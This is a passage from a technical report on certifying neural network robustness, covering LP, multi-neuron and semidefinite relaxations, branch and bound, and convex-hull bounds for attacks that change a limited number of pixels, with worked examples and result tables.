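Adding the new inequalities to the LP more than doubled the number of images it certified on the six-layer network. FastC2V certified more images than the triangle LP on six of the seven networks. The exception was the large convolutional network, which a certified training method had made easier to verify. On the nine-layer network, FastC2V certified 85 more images than the triangle LP in about a fiftieth of the time, although it bounds each neuron with only two lines.

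The hull is the tightest possible relaxation of a neuron whose inputs vary independently. Inputs to the first layer vary independently if the attacker's input set is a box. In later layers, the inputs are outputs of other neurons, and the box around them includes combinations that the network never produces.

### Constraints on several neurons at once

Even in the first layer, tightening each neuron separately does not give an exact bound for every output. In network A, the true maximum of $f - x_1$ is 1. The inequalities above still allow $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ when both inputs are 0, so they give a maximum of 2, no better than the triangles.

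In 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced constraints that cover several ReLUs together. Their worked example happens to use the same two hidden neurons as network A, for which they derive

$$2z_1 + 2z_2 - \hat z_1 - \hat z_2 \;\le\; 2.$$

Since $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - t = |t|$ for any number $t$, this constraint means $|\hat z_1| + |\hat z_2| \le 2$. It holds because the left-hand side is twice the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$. Since $\hat z_1 + \hat z_2 = 2x_1$, it also gives $f - x_1 \le 1$, which is exact. In the original example, the goal is to prove that $z_1 + 2z_2$ never exceeds 4. The triangle relaxation gives a maximum of 5, and adding the constraint lowers it to 4.

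The general method, k-ReLU, divides the unstable neurons of a layer into groups of $k$, putting those with the largest triangles together. For each group, it bounds the weighted sums of the pre-activations with coefficients of $-1$, 0 or 1, not all zero. These $3^k - 1$ bounds enclose the group's pre-activations in a polytope. The method then cuts the polytope into $2^k$ pieces, one for each on/off combination of the neurons, and takes the convex hull of the pieces together with their ReLU outputs. The computation needed for the hull can grow exponentially with $k$, so Singh and colleagues compute it directly only for pairs and triples.

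On the MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, pairs reduced the volume of the box enclosing the output scores by a factor of nearly nine million compared with triangles, and triples reduced it by a factor of about 1.5 billion. Because the volume is the product of the ranges of ten scores, each range shrank by a geometric average factor of only about 5 for pairs and 8 for triples.

kPoly, the verifier built on this method, certified 506 images on that network, compared with 307 for the triangle LP and 528 for OptC2V. OptC2V certified more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks. Relaxing one neuron at a time can therefore remove some of the error that seems to require joint constraints, if the relaxation keeps the shared inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* suggests combining the two approaches but does not test this.

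Joint constraints for a whole network take a long time to compute. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generate them for only two or three neurons from one layer in each round. They choose the neurons with a score adapted from a branch-and-bound rule that estimates the output's range for each state of a neuron. To tighten a joint constraint, they bound it separately for every on/off combination of the chosen neurons and keep the loosest bound, which is valid for all the combinations.

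Shmuel and Katz added this step to Marabou, an existing complete verifier, and ran 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks with a limit of almost four hours each. Marabou alone solved 202 queries and the partial method solved 301. A full version, with joint constraints for nearly all neurons, solved only 94, mostly because it ran out of time. On a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, Marabou alone solved 33 of 100 queries, the partial method solved 98, and the full version solved none. The full version's tighter bounds could still help where it had time to finish. On one network with multiplication and softmax layers, it solved all 36 queries while the partial method solved 29, but it took 6,485 seconds per solved query, compared with 54 for the partial method.

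This is indirect evidence for ReLU verification, because none of the six networks used ReLUs alone. Most used LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The joint constraints also tightened only the initial bounds, and Marabou used ordinary propagation after every split.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A ReLU with pre-activation $\hat z$ and output $z$ satisfies $z(z - \hat z) = 0$, because $z$ is either 0 or equal to $\hat z$. An LP cannot express this product. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two values with a new variable, collects these variables in a matrix $M$, and requires $v^\top M v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. True products always satisfy this condition, since $v^\top M v$ is then a square, but other matrices satisfy it too, so the relaxation can still introduce error. The solving time grows roughly with the cube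 of the number of neurons.

Products are especially useful when a single limit covers the attacker's changes to the whole image. In an ℓ2-ball of radius $\rho$, the Euclidean length of the change is at most $\rho$, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. Ordinary linear bound propagation computes its ReLU bounds for a box around the ball. With $n$ pixels, the corners of that box are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the original image as the attacker can go.

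*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the full LP with a full semidefinite relaxation on a small MNIST network with $\rho = 1$. The LP certified 9% of 200 images and the semidefinite relaxation certified 53%, while an attack showed that at most 54% were robust. Both methods used the same ℓ2-ball and the same pre-activation bounds, so the difference comes from how they relax the ReLUs. The LP took 75 seconds per image. The semidefinite relaxation took about 18 minutes and was too slow for every other network in the study.

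SDP-CROWN, the method they propose, recovers part of this gain without a semidefinite solver. Suppose the pre-activations of a layer lie in a ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat z^0$, and the verifier needs a linear lower bound $g^\top \hat z + d$ on the weighted sum $c^\top z$ of the outputs. The method takes the slopes $g$ from ordinary propagation and replaces the offset $d$ with

$$d = -\frac12\Big(\lambda\big(\rho^2 - \|\hat z^0\|_2^2\big) + \frac1\lambda \sum_i \varphi_i^2\Big), \qquad \varphi_i = \min\{c_i - g_i - \lambda \hat z^0_i,\; g_i + \lambda \hat z^0_i,\; 0\}.$$

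The multiplier $\lambda$ comes from the dual of the semidefinite relaxation, and every positive value gives a valid bound. The verifier can therefore tune it by gradient steps along with the slopes, which adds one parameter per layer.

If two pre-activations lie in a disc of radius 1 around zero, the largest possible $z_1 + z_2$ is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The chords give $(\hat z_1 + \hat z_2)/2 + 1$, which reaches 1.71 on the disc. With the best $\lambda$, the offset falls from 1 to 0.71 and the bound is exact. For $n$ neurons and a ball centred at zero, the offset shrinks by a factor of at most $\sqrt n$. (One passage of the paper has "at least" instead, which contradicts its own theorem.)

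On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, α-CROWN certified 2.5% of images and SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%, close to the upper bound of 72.5% set by attacks. But Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Multiplying the layers' constants together certified 47.5% of images on this network in about a second, 16 percentage points fewer than SDP-CROWN.

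SDP-CROWN depends on this kind of training because the sets it uses to enclose possible values can become too wide between layers. A weight matrix generally turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes. The new ellipsoid can be much wider in directions where the tilted one is thin. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the tilted ellipsoid and tune the slopes $g$ freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. Doing this exactly requires a large semidefinite constraint at every step, because the bound depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. They replace that eigenvalue with an upper limit computed from the sizes of the entries in each row, which a GPU can evaluate quickly for convolutional layers.

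The next table gives the share of images each method certified on five networks trained without the Lipschitz restriction. β-CROWN is α-CROWN with branch and bound.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training, 0.15 | 3% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
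| CIFAR-10, normal training, 8/255 | 5% | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

The gain over SDP-CROWN comes from both tuning the slopes and keeping the tilted ellipsoid. In a separate comparison of margins on unregularised networks, tuning the slopes tightened the bounds, and keeping the tilted ellipsoid tightened them further. On the regularised networks, the variants gave nearly the same bounds because the simpler enclosure was already close to the true set.

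The 2026 results cast some doubt on the earlier figure of 53% for the full semidefinite relaxation. Chiu and colleagues report an attack limit of 50.5% for the same small MNIST network and radius, and a sound verifier can't certify more images than that. If both studies used the same 200 images, one of the figures is wrong. Either way, the semidefinite relaxation came far closer to the limit than the LP did.

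Requiring every product variable to be non-negative tightens a semidefinite relaxation further. This is valid when the relaxation uses $z$ and $z - \hat z$, since neither is ever negative. *(DNN)²* shows with the two hidden neurons of network A that the extra condition shrinks the region of allowed outputs. In its main tests, the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances. The tests used random networks with two inputs and small hidden layers, so they don't show whether the result holds for trained image classifiers.

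The computation needed to solve that relaxation grows quickly, and a standard solver ran out of memory on a toy network with eleven hidden layers of eleven neurons. *(DNN)²* avoids the large matrix by searching only over matrices of rank two, which is a much smaller but non-convex problem. A local minimum may lie above the relaxation's true minimum, so it can't be used as a bound until a certificate proves that it is global. Finding this certificate currently requires solving another semidefinite program as large as the original.

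### Splitting on ReLU signs

Branch and bound removes triangle relaxations instead of tightening them. Each split fixes a neuron on or off, which makes the neuron linear and adds the sign of its pre-activation as a constraint.

In network A, the LP maximum before any split is 3. With neuron 1 off, it falls to 2. With neuron 1 on, it is still 3, because at $x = (1, 1)$ the pre-activation of neuron 2 is 0 and its chord is too high by 1. The overall bound is the larger of the two, so splitting neuron 1 alone does not improve it. Splitting neuron 2 as well, in the branch where neuron 1 is on, lowers the maximum to 2 in both resulting cases and makes the overall bound exact. If the correct class has the constant score 2.5, as before, the verifier proves the branch where neuron 1 is off without splitting it further, so it ends with three cases instead of the four on/off combinations.

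The choice of neuron matters more for other outputs. For the earlier output $g = 2z_1 + z_2$, the rule of Anderson and colleagues selected the wrong neuron. The example in Li, Song and Li's 2026 paper on branching suggests ranking neurons instead by the error each makes at the relaxed solution, which correctly selects neuron 2 for $g$. This measure is less helpful in network A, where the LP reaches its maximum at every input with $x_1 = 1$, so the ranking depends on which solution the solver returns. The whole error comes from neuron 2 at $x_2 = 1$ and from neuron 1 at $x_2 = -1$.

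A split can also tighten the bounds of other neurons, because its constraint excludes part of the input box. Suppose that both inputs lie in $[-1, 1]$, that a split requires $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, and that the verifier has stored the lower bound $2x_1 + x_2$ for a later neuron. Over the original box this bound gives $-3$. Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, has a cheap version that shrinks the box to $[0, 1]^2$, which raises the bound to 0. A second version, complete clipping, minimises the stored function directly under the new constraint. With one constraint, the dual has a single multiplier $\beta$, and here it is

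$$\max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \beta - |2 - \beta| - |1 - \beta|.$$

This function is piecewise linear, with breakpoints at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. Checking these points gives a maximum of 1 at $\beta = 2$, and this maximum equals the exact minimum of the stored function.

In the best case Zhou and colleagues report, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%. It doesn't help in network A, where the constraint $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ leaves the ranges of both inputs and of $\hat z_2$ unchanged. α,β-CROWN, which includes clipping, won the 2025 competition. This shows that branch and bound with fast propagation is competitive, but not how much clipping contributed, because the competition ranked entire tools.

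Branching cannot always make up for a loose relaxation within a practical time limit. In the 2025 tests by Chiu and colleagues, branching raised the share of inputs α-CROWN certified on the small MNIST network from 1.5% to 36%. On a large convolutional MNIST network, α-CROWN certified nothing with or without branching, although the upper bound from attacks was 84%.

### Time spent and gap closed

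The studies used different machines, so their run times are not directly comparable. The table below instead compares each method with the one it extends, on the same networks. "Gap closed" is the increase in certified images divided by the difference between the attack limit and the number of images the original method certified. Some images within that limit may not be robust, so the true share of the gap closed could be higher.

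| Change | Attack and networks | Gap closed | Time compared with the starting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-wise inequalities added to the triangle LP | box, seven networks | 23–46% | 1.2–4.1 times |
| Input-wise inequalities added to propagation | box, seven networks | 14–30% | 2–14 times |
| α-CROWN to SDP-CROWN | ℓ2, nine regularised networks | 59–96% | 0.7–3.2 times |
| α-CROWN to SDP-CROWN | ℓ2, five unregularised networks | 13–42% | 2.9–3.6 times |
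| SDP-CROWN to affine-image | ℓ2, five unregularised networks | 41–88% | 0.6–3.1 times |
| Branching added to α-CROWN | ℓ2, five unregularised networks | 3–28% | 45–60 times |
| Branching added to affine-image | ℓ2, five unregularised networks | 29–75% | 1.6–2.6 times |

Branching was far more productive on these networks when it started from the tighter relaxation. With affine-image bounds, many images needed little or no splitting, whereas β-CROWN spent most of its 150-second limit on a typical image. Tightening the relaxation first might not be the better use of time for box attacks, since ordinary propagation is much less loose there.

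For large networks, the best results depend on how the network was trained. On the regularised CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, affine-image bounds with branching certified 70.5% of images, two points below the attack limit. The unregularised networks in the same study were smaller, yet between 11% and 14.5% of images remained undecided on the three CIFAR-10 ones. For box attacks, OptC2V left 383 images undecided on the MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, despite running for almost an hour on each image.

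## Limiting how many inputs may change: what can be proved

The relaxations so far all start from a convex set of inputs, usually a box. If the attacker may change at most $t$ pixels, the allowed images form an ℓ0-ball, which is not convex. A linear program (LP) must then use a convex set that encloses the ball, and the choice of set affects the bounds on both the hidden neurons and the final margin. Even the smallest such set can make a robust network impossible to certify, however tightly the verifier relaxes the ReLUs.

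### Three convex sets around the ℓ0-ball

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compare three enclosing sets. To describe them, they measure how far each pixel has moved as a fraction of the distance it may move in that direction:

$$\delta_i(x) = \begin{cases} (x_i - x^0_i)\,/\,(\overline{x}_i - x^0_i) & \text{if } x_i > x^0_i, \\ (x^0_i - x_i)\,/\,(x^0_i - \underline{x}_i) & \text{if } x_i < x^0_i, \\ 0 & \text{if } x_i = x^0_i. \end{cases}$$

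For a pixel with range $[-1, 1]$, a move from 0 to 0.3 gives $\delta = 0.3$, while a move from 0.7 to 0.3 gives $\delta = 0.4/1.7 \approx 0.235$. If the original value is already at one end of the range, $\delta$ counts as infinite for any move beyond that end.

- The bounding box requires $\delta_i(x) \le 1$ for every pixel. It respects the pixel ranges but ignores the budget.
- The scaled polytope requires $\sum_i \delta_i(x) \le t$. It respects the budget but lets a single pixel leave its range. If every pixel has the range $[-1, 1]$ and the original value 0, this is the ordinary ℓ1-ball of radius $t$.
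- The convex hull of the ℓ0-ball is the intersection of the other two sets, so it requires both conditions.

The description of the hull is a theorem. According to Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, earlier work on word substitutions enclosed the hull in a simplex because handling the hull itself was considered infeasible.

The hull contains many images that the attacker is not allowed to produce. For a budget of five pixels, it includes the image halfway between two five-pixel changes that share no pixels, because each of its ten changed pixels has $\delta_i \le 1/2$. It also includes images in which 50 pixels have each moved a tenth of the way to the end of their range, or all 784 have each moved about 0.6% of the way.

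### Why the intersection is the hull

One half of the proof shows that the intersection of the box and the polytope contains the hull. Every image in the ℓ0-ball satisfies both conditions, because each changed pixel contributes at most 1 to the sum and at most $t$ pixels change. The intersection therefore contains the ball. It is also convex, because the box and the polytope are, so it contains the hull.

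To prove the other half, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen look at the extreme points of the intersection, which are the points that do not lie strictly between two other points of the set. A closed and bounded convex set is the convex hull of its extreme points, so they only need to show that every extreme point belongs to the ℓ0-ball.

Suppose a point of the intersection has a pixel strictly between its original value and an end of its range, so that $0 < \delta_i < 1$. If the sum of all the $\delta$ values is below $t$, this pixel can change slightly in either direction while the point stays in the set. The point is then halfway between two others in the set, so it is not extreme. If the sum is exactly $t$, a second pixel must also have a fractional $\delta$, because $t$ is a whole number and zeros, ones and a single fraction cannot add up to a whole number. Slightly raising either of these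 two $\delta$ values and lowering the other by the same amount keeps the sum at $t$, so the point is again halfway between two others in the set and is not extreme.

Therefore, every $\delta_i$ is 0 or 1 at an extreme point. Their sum is at most $t$, so at most $t$ pixels have changed, and the point is in the ℓ0-ball.

The theorem also implies that relaxing the pixel variables $s_i$ of the exact problem to fractions gives exactly the hull. The constraints on $x_i$ require $s_i \ge \delta_i(x)$, and the remaining constraints are $s_i \le 1$ and $\sum_i s_i \le t$. Suitable fractions exist exactly when every $\delta_i(x)$ is at most 1 and their sum is at most $t$, which is the theorem's condition for $x$ to be in the hull. Keeping the $s_i$ in the LP is also practical, because each $\delta_i$ is the larger of two linear expressions, and without the $s_i$ the condition on the sum could require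 up to $2^k$ inequalities for $k$ pixels.

In a colour image, a pixel's channels share one $s_i$, which must be at least as large as each channel's $\delta$ value. The budget condition then limits the sum of each pixel's largest $\delta$. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that this version is also exact.

### The top-t bound

Linear bound propagation only needs the minimum and maximum of linear functions over the input set. For a function $g(x) = w^\top x + b$, write

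$$g(x) = g(x^0) + \sum_i w_i (x_i - x^0_i), \qquad d_i = \min\{\,w_i(\underline{x}_i - x^0_i),\; w_i(\overline{x}_i - x^0_i)\,\}.$$

The number $d_i$ is the most that pixel $i$ can lower $g$. It is never positive, because the pixel can also stay unchanged.

On the ℓ0-ball, at most $t$ terms of the sum differ from zero, and term $i$ is at least $d_i$. The minimum, called the top-t bound, is therefore $g(x^0)$ plus the sum of the $t$ lowest values of $d_i$. The attacker reaches this minimum by moving each of those $t$ pixels to the end of its range that lowers $g$. The maximum is computed the same way from the $t$ largest increases. In a colour image, $d_i$ is the sum of the lowest contributions from each of the pixel's channels.

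The top-t bound is also exact for the convex hull of the ℓ0-ball. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of images in the ball. A linear function's value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at those images, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of those values.

On the box, every pixel can contribute, so the minimum is $g(x^0)$ plus the sum of all the $d_i$. On the polytope, each term is at least $d_i \delta_i(x)$ and the $\delta$ values sum to at most $t$. The minimum is therefore $g(x^0) + t \cdot \min_i d_i$, which the attacker reaches by putting the whole budget on the pixel with the lowest $d_i$.

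Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen work through a neuron that computes $2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3$. Each input has the range $[-1, 1]$, the original input is $(-0.3,\, 0,\, 0.65)$, and at most two inputs may change. The neuron's original value is $-0.6 + 4.55 = 3.95$. Changing $y_1$, $y_2$ or $y_3$ alone can lower this value by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55 respectively, and raise it by at most 2.6, 3 or 2.45.

| Input set | Lower bound | Upper bound |
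|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 3.95 − 1.4 − 3 − 11.55 = −12 | 3.95 + 2.6 + 3 + 2.45 = 12 |
| Scaled polytope | 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15 | 3.95 + 2 × 3 = 9.95 |
| Convex hull (top-t) | 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6 | 3.95 + 2.6 + 3 = 9.55 |

The polytope gives a worse lower bound than the box but a better upper bound, so neither is always preferable. The hull is at least as good as both. In the full example, this neuron feeds into a small network, and the verifier must show that the network's output is non-negative. Top-t proves this by giving the output range $[0.05, 31.15]$. The box gives $[-1, 32]$ and fails to prove it, as does the polytope.

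Computing top-t bounds takes time proportional to the number of pixels, as it does for bounds over a box, because the $t$ lowest values can be found without sorting all of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen credit the idea to two papers from 2020, which assumed one channel and the range $[0, 1]$. In an appendix to a 2018 paper, Dvijotham and colleagues had already given a closed form for inputs with at most $k$ non-zero entries.

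*Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant to prove that networks trained to find the non-zero entries of a sparse signal from a small number of measurements always find the right ones. The proof covers every signal with exactly $l$ non-zero entries, each between $\epsilon$ and 1. Because exactly $l$ entries must be non-zero, the minimum may have to include entries that raise the function. To minimise $2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3$ with $l = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the lowest contributions the three entries can make when non-zero are 0.2, −1 and 0.3, and the minimum is the sum of the two lowest, $-1 + 0.2 = -0.8$. Without this formula, the method would need a separate box for each of the $\binom{n}{l}$ sets of non-zero entries.

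### Why nearly equal volumes give different bounds

For a large number of pixels, the polytope and the hull have almost the same volume. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen derive both volumes:

$$\frac{\text{vol(polytope)}}{\text{vol(box)}} = \frac{t^k}{k!}, \qquad \frac{\text{vol(hull)}}{\text{vol(polytope)}} = \sum_{r=0}^{t-1} (-1)^r \binom{k}{r} \Big(1 - \frac{r}{t}\Big)^k.$$

Neither ratio depends on the original image. The hull's share of the box is the probability that $k$ random numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, add up to at most $t$.

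With three pixels and a budget of two, the polytope's volume is 60% larger than the hull's. With 20 pixels and the same budget, it is only about 0.002% larger. For an MNIST image and a budget of five, the excess is below one part in $10^{73}$, while the box is more than $10^{1382}$ times as large as the hull. Judged by volume alone, the polytope would be an almost perfect substitute for the hull, and the box would be useless.

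The bounds do not follow this pattern because a linear function reaches its extremes at corners, and the corners of a high-dimensional set contain almost none of its volume. In the example above, the polytope's bound of $-19.15$ occurs at $y_3 = 0.65 - 2 \times 1.65 = -2.65$, far outside the range $[-1, 1]$, so the box cuts this corner off. The piece that the box removes for one pixel is a copy of the polytope scaled by $1 - 1/t$ in all $k$ directions. Its share of the volume is therefore $(1 - 1/t)^k$, which is about $10^{-76}$ for 784 pixels and a budget of five. But at the corner itself, that pixel changes by five times the allowed amount.

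How much looser the polytope's bound is than the hull's depends on the weights. If every pixel has the same $d_i$, the two bounds are equal. If one pixel can lower the function by 1 and the others have no effect, the polytope allows a drop of $t$, while the hull and the box allow only 1. When $t = 1$, the polytope lies inside the box and equals the hull. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's measured success rates also follow the bounds rather than the volumes.

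### How the budget reaches the hidden neurons

The dual verifier of Dvijotham and colleagues can handle a limit on how many inputs change, together with a limit on the size of each change. It accepts any bounded input set over which a linear function is easy to maximise. The set appears in only one term of the dual bound, and top-t gives the maximum needed there. None of their experiments limited the number of changed inputs.

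For ReLU networks, the dual verifier's best bound equals the triangle LP's. A linear function has the same maximum over the ℓ0-ball and its convex hull, so the dual verifier with a budget computes the LP's answer over the hull, provided that both use the same pre-activation bounds. The paper offers two ways to get these bounds. One is interval arithmetic, which starts from the range of each input and so ignores the budget. The other is to bound each hidden neuron by solving a relaxed problem over the actual input set.

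The choice between these options can decide whether a proof succeeds. The calculations for networks A and B below, the split of the error into two gaps, and the argument about the hull are original to this report.

In network A, the pre-activations are $\hat z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $\hat z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the output is $f = z_1 + z_2$. Over the box $[-1, 1]^2$, the LP gave a maximum of 3 instead of the true 2. Now let the original input be $(0, 0)$ and the budget be one, so the attacker can change either $x_1$ or $x_2$ but not both. The convex hull of the allowed inputs is the diamond $|x_1| + |x_2| \le 1$. The true maximum of $f$ is still 2, at $(1, 0)$.

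By the top-1 bound, each pre-activation now lies in $[-1, 1]$ instead of $[-2, 2]$. The chord becomes $z \le (\hat z + 1)/2$, and adding the two chords gives

$$f \;\le\; \frac{\hat z_1 + \hat z_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 1 \;\le\; 2.$$

The LP is now exact. But if the verifier applies the budget only at the input and keeps the old hidden bounds, the chords still give $f \le x_1 + 2$. The input $(1, 0)$ is allowed, so the LP still reaches 3 there.

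| Input set in the LP | Hidden bounds | LP maximum of $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Box | [−2, 2] | 3 |
| Hull | [−2, 2] | 3 |
| Box | [−1, 1] | 2 |
| Hull | [−1, 1] | 2 |

The whole improvement comes from the hidden bounds. With the bounds $[-1, 1]$, the triangles alone force $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ to lie between $-1$ and 1, which defines the same diamond as the hull.

The effect can be much larger for an image. Consider a first-layer neuron with 784 weights of equal size, where every pixel starts in the middle of its range. Its pre-activation interval is 784/5, or about 157, times as wide over the full box as it is with a budget of five pixels. If the interval is centred on zero, the triangle's greatest error is a quarter of the width, so the budget reduces this error by the same factor. If the interval is centred elsewhere, the budget may make the neuron stable, which removes its triangle.

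For each neuron in deeper layers, the verifier carries a linear lower and a linear upper function back to the input and applies top-t to both. Deng and colleagues prove layer by layer that the resulting bounds are valid for every image in the ball. If the bounds on all earlier layers are valid, then so are the straight lines that replace the ReLUs and the linear functions built from them.

### Fractional budgets

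Correct hidden bounds do not always rescue the proof. Network B has two inputs in $[0, 1]$, the original $(0, 0)$ and a budget of one. Its output is

$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2),$$

and the verifier wants its minimum. If only $x_1$ changes, the three terms are $x_1$, 0 and $1 - x_1$, which add up to 1. The same holds if only $x_2$ changes. So $F = 1$ on the entire ℓ0-ball.

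The hull is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. It contains the point $(½, ½)$, where all three pre-activations are 0 and the network outputs 0. An LP over the hull also gives a minimum of 0, since no relaxed ReLU output can be negative. Suppose $F$ is the score of the correct class and the only rival has a constant score of 0.5. The true minimum margin is 0.5, but the LP gives $-0.5$, which is too low to prove robustness.

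The error arises because this point uses half of the budget on each pixel. The triangle relaxations do not cause it, since the real network outputs 0 at this point. Restricting each pixel to the values 0 and 1, as in graph networks with binary attributes, would not help, because the convex hull of the allowed inputs would be the same triangle.

Tuning the slopes in linear bound propagation doesn't help either. By the top-1 bound, the third pre-activation lies in $[0, 1]$, so that neuron is stable. The other two lie in $[-1, 1]$ and need lower slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ between 0 and 1. Propagation gives

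$$F \;\ge\; 1 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 - 1)\,x_1 - (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 + 1)\,x_2,$$

and the minimum of the right-hand side over the ℓ0-ball is $-|\alpha_1 - \alpha_2|$. The best choice is any pair of equal slopes, with a bound of 0.

By duality, no other choice of slopes gives a better bound. The top-1 bound minimises each linear function over the ball, which gives the same value as minimising it over the hull. The best slopes therefore solve the dual of the LP over the hull, whose minimum is 0. The same limit follows without duality, because any linear function that stays below $F$ at $(½, ½)$ is at most 0 there. Its value at that point is the average of its values at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so it is at most 0 at at least one of these two allowed inputs.

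Splitting the ReLUs into on and off cases makes each one exact but also leaves the bound at 0. Neuron 1 is on when $x_1 \ge x_2$ and neuron 2 is on when $x_2 \ge x_1$. The point $(½, ½)$ lies on the boundary for both neurons, so it belongs to all four cases. When neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, for example, the output is $1 - 2x_2$, which is 0 at that point.

A verifier could do better by considering only the allowed images that satisfy $x_1 \ge x_2$. All of them have $x_2 = 0$, and the output on them is 1. But the top-t formula no longer gives the exact minimum once a linear constraint is added to the ball. Branch and bound normally adds the split constraint to the linear function with a multiplier and then minimises the result over the input set, which is equivalent to intersecting the constraint with the hull.

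### The cardinality gap and the ReLU gap

Networks A and B isolate two sources of error, which can be measured separately. Let $m_0$ be the true minimum margin over the ℓ0-ball, $m_H$ the true minimum over its hull, and $m_{LP}$ the LP's minimum over the hull. The cardinality gap is $m_0 - m_H$, and the ReLU gap is $m_H - m_{LP}$. Their sum is the relaxation error, because $m_H$ cancels:

$$m_0 - m_{LP} \;=\; (m_0 - m_H) + (m_H - m_{LP}).$$

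The cardinality gap is never negative, because the hull contains the ball. The ReLU gap is never negative if the pre-activation bounds hold on the whole hull, as bounds from top-t propagation do. Bounds that are exact for the ball may not hold on the hull, and the LP minimum could then exceed $m_H$.

In networks with one hidden layer, the signs of the output weights partly determine which gap occurs. If every hidden neuron lowers the margin, the margin is a concave function of the input, meaning its value at an average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points. Its minimum over the hull then equals its minimum over the ball, so the cardinality gap is zero. Network A is an example when the correct class has a constant score and the rival's score is $f$.

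If every hidden neuron raises the margin, the LP makes each relaxed output as small as possible. The smallest outputs lie on the triangle's lower edges, which are the ReLU itself, so the ReLU gap is zero. The margin is convex in this case, so an average of several allowed images can have a lower margin than any of those images, as in network B. A network with weights of both signs can have both the ReLU gap and the gap from averaging.

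A gap in one layer can also create an error in the next. For example, network B could have a fourth neuron with the pre-activation $\hat z_4 = F - ½$, and the margin could be $2F - 3z_4$. On the ball, $F$ is always 1, so $\hat z_4$ is ½ and the margin is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. Top-1 propagation gives $F$ the range $[0, 2]$, which makes the fourth neuron unstable with the bounds $[-½, 1½]$. Its chord is $z_4 \le 0.75F$, so the LP's minimum margin is $2 \times 2 - 3 \times 1.5 = -0.5$, reached at $x = (0, 0)$ with relaxed outputs of ½, ½ and 1 in the first three neurons. The true minimum over the hull is 0, at $(½, ½)$.

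| Example, with its margin | Minimum over the ball | Minimum over the hull | LP minimum | Cardinality gap | ReLU gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, $2.5 - f$, hidden bounds [−2, 2] | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Network A, $2.5 - f$, hidden bounds [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Network B, $F - 0.5$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Network B with a fourth neuron, $2F - 3z_4$ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

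Some results about boxes also apply to the ReLU gap here, because the hull, like a box, is a convex polytope. For one hidden layer, the limit of Anderson and colleagues holds with the top-t bounds in place of the box bounds. This change lowers the limit from 2 to 1 in network A. The limit does not apply to the cardinality gap, and for network B it is 0 even though the LP's minimum is too low by 1.

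### A top-t certificate covers the whole hull

The failure on network B is an example of a general rule. If top-t propagation proves that a network is robust on the ℓ0-ball, the proof also holds for every image in the hull. The rule follows by induction over the layers.

1. In the first hidden layer, each pre-activation is a linear function of the input. Its top-t bounds are its exact extremes over the ball, which are the same as its extremes over the hull. The bounds therefore hold for every point of the hull.
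2. Suppose that the bounds on all earlier layers hold on the hull. For every point of the hull, each earlier neuron's pre-activation is then between its $l$ and $u$, so the straight lines that replace its ReLU are valid there. The linear lower function that propagation computes for a neuron in the next layer therefore stays below that neuron's true pre-activation everywhere on the hull. The top-t bound is the minimum of this linear function over the ball, which is also its minimum over the hull. The new lower bound holds on the hull, and so does the new upper bound by the same reasoning.
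3. The margin is one more linear combination of the last hidden layer's outputs, so the same step applies. If its top-t bound is positive, the real network has a positive margin at every point of the hull.

Deng and colleagues' layer-by-layer proof has the same structure, but they state the result only for the allowed images. They note that the verifier uses the input set only when it minimizes or maximizes a linear function over it. Extending their result to the hull only requires adding that a linear function has the same minimum and maximum over both sets.

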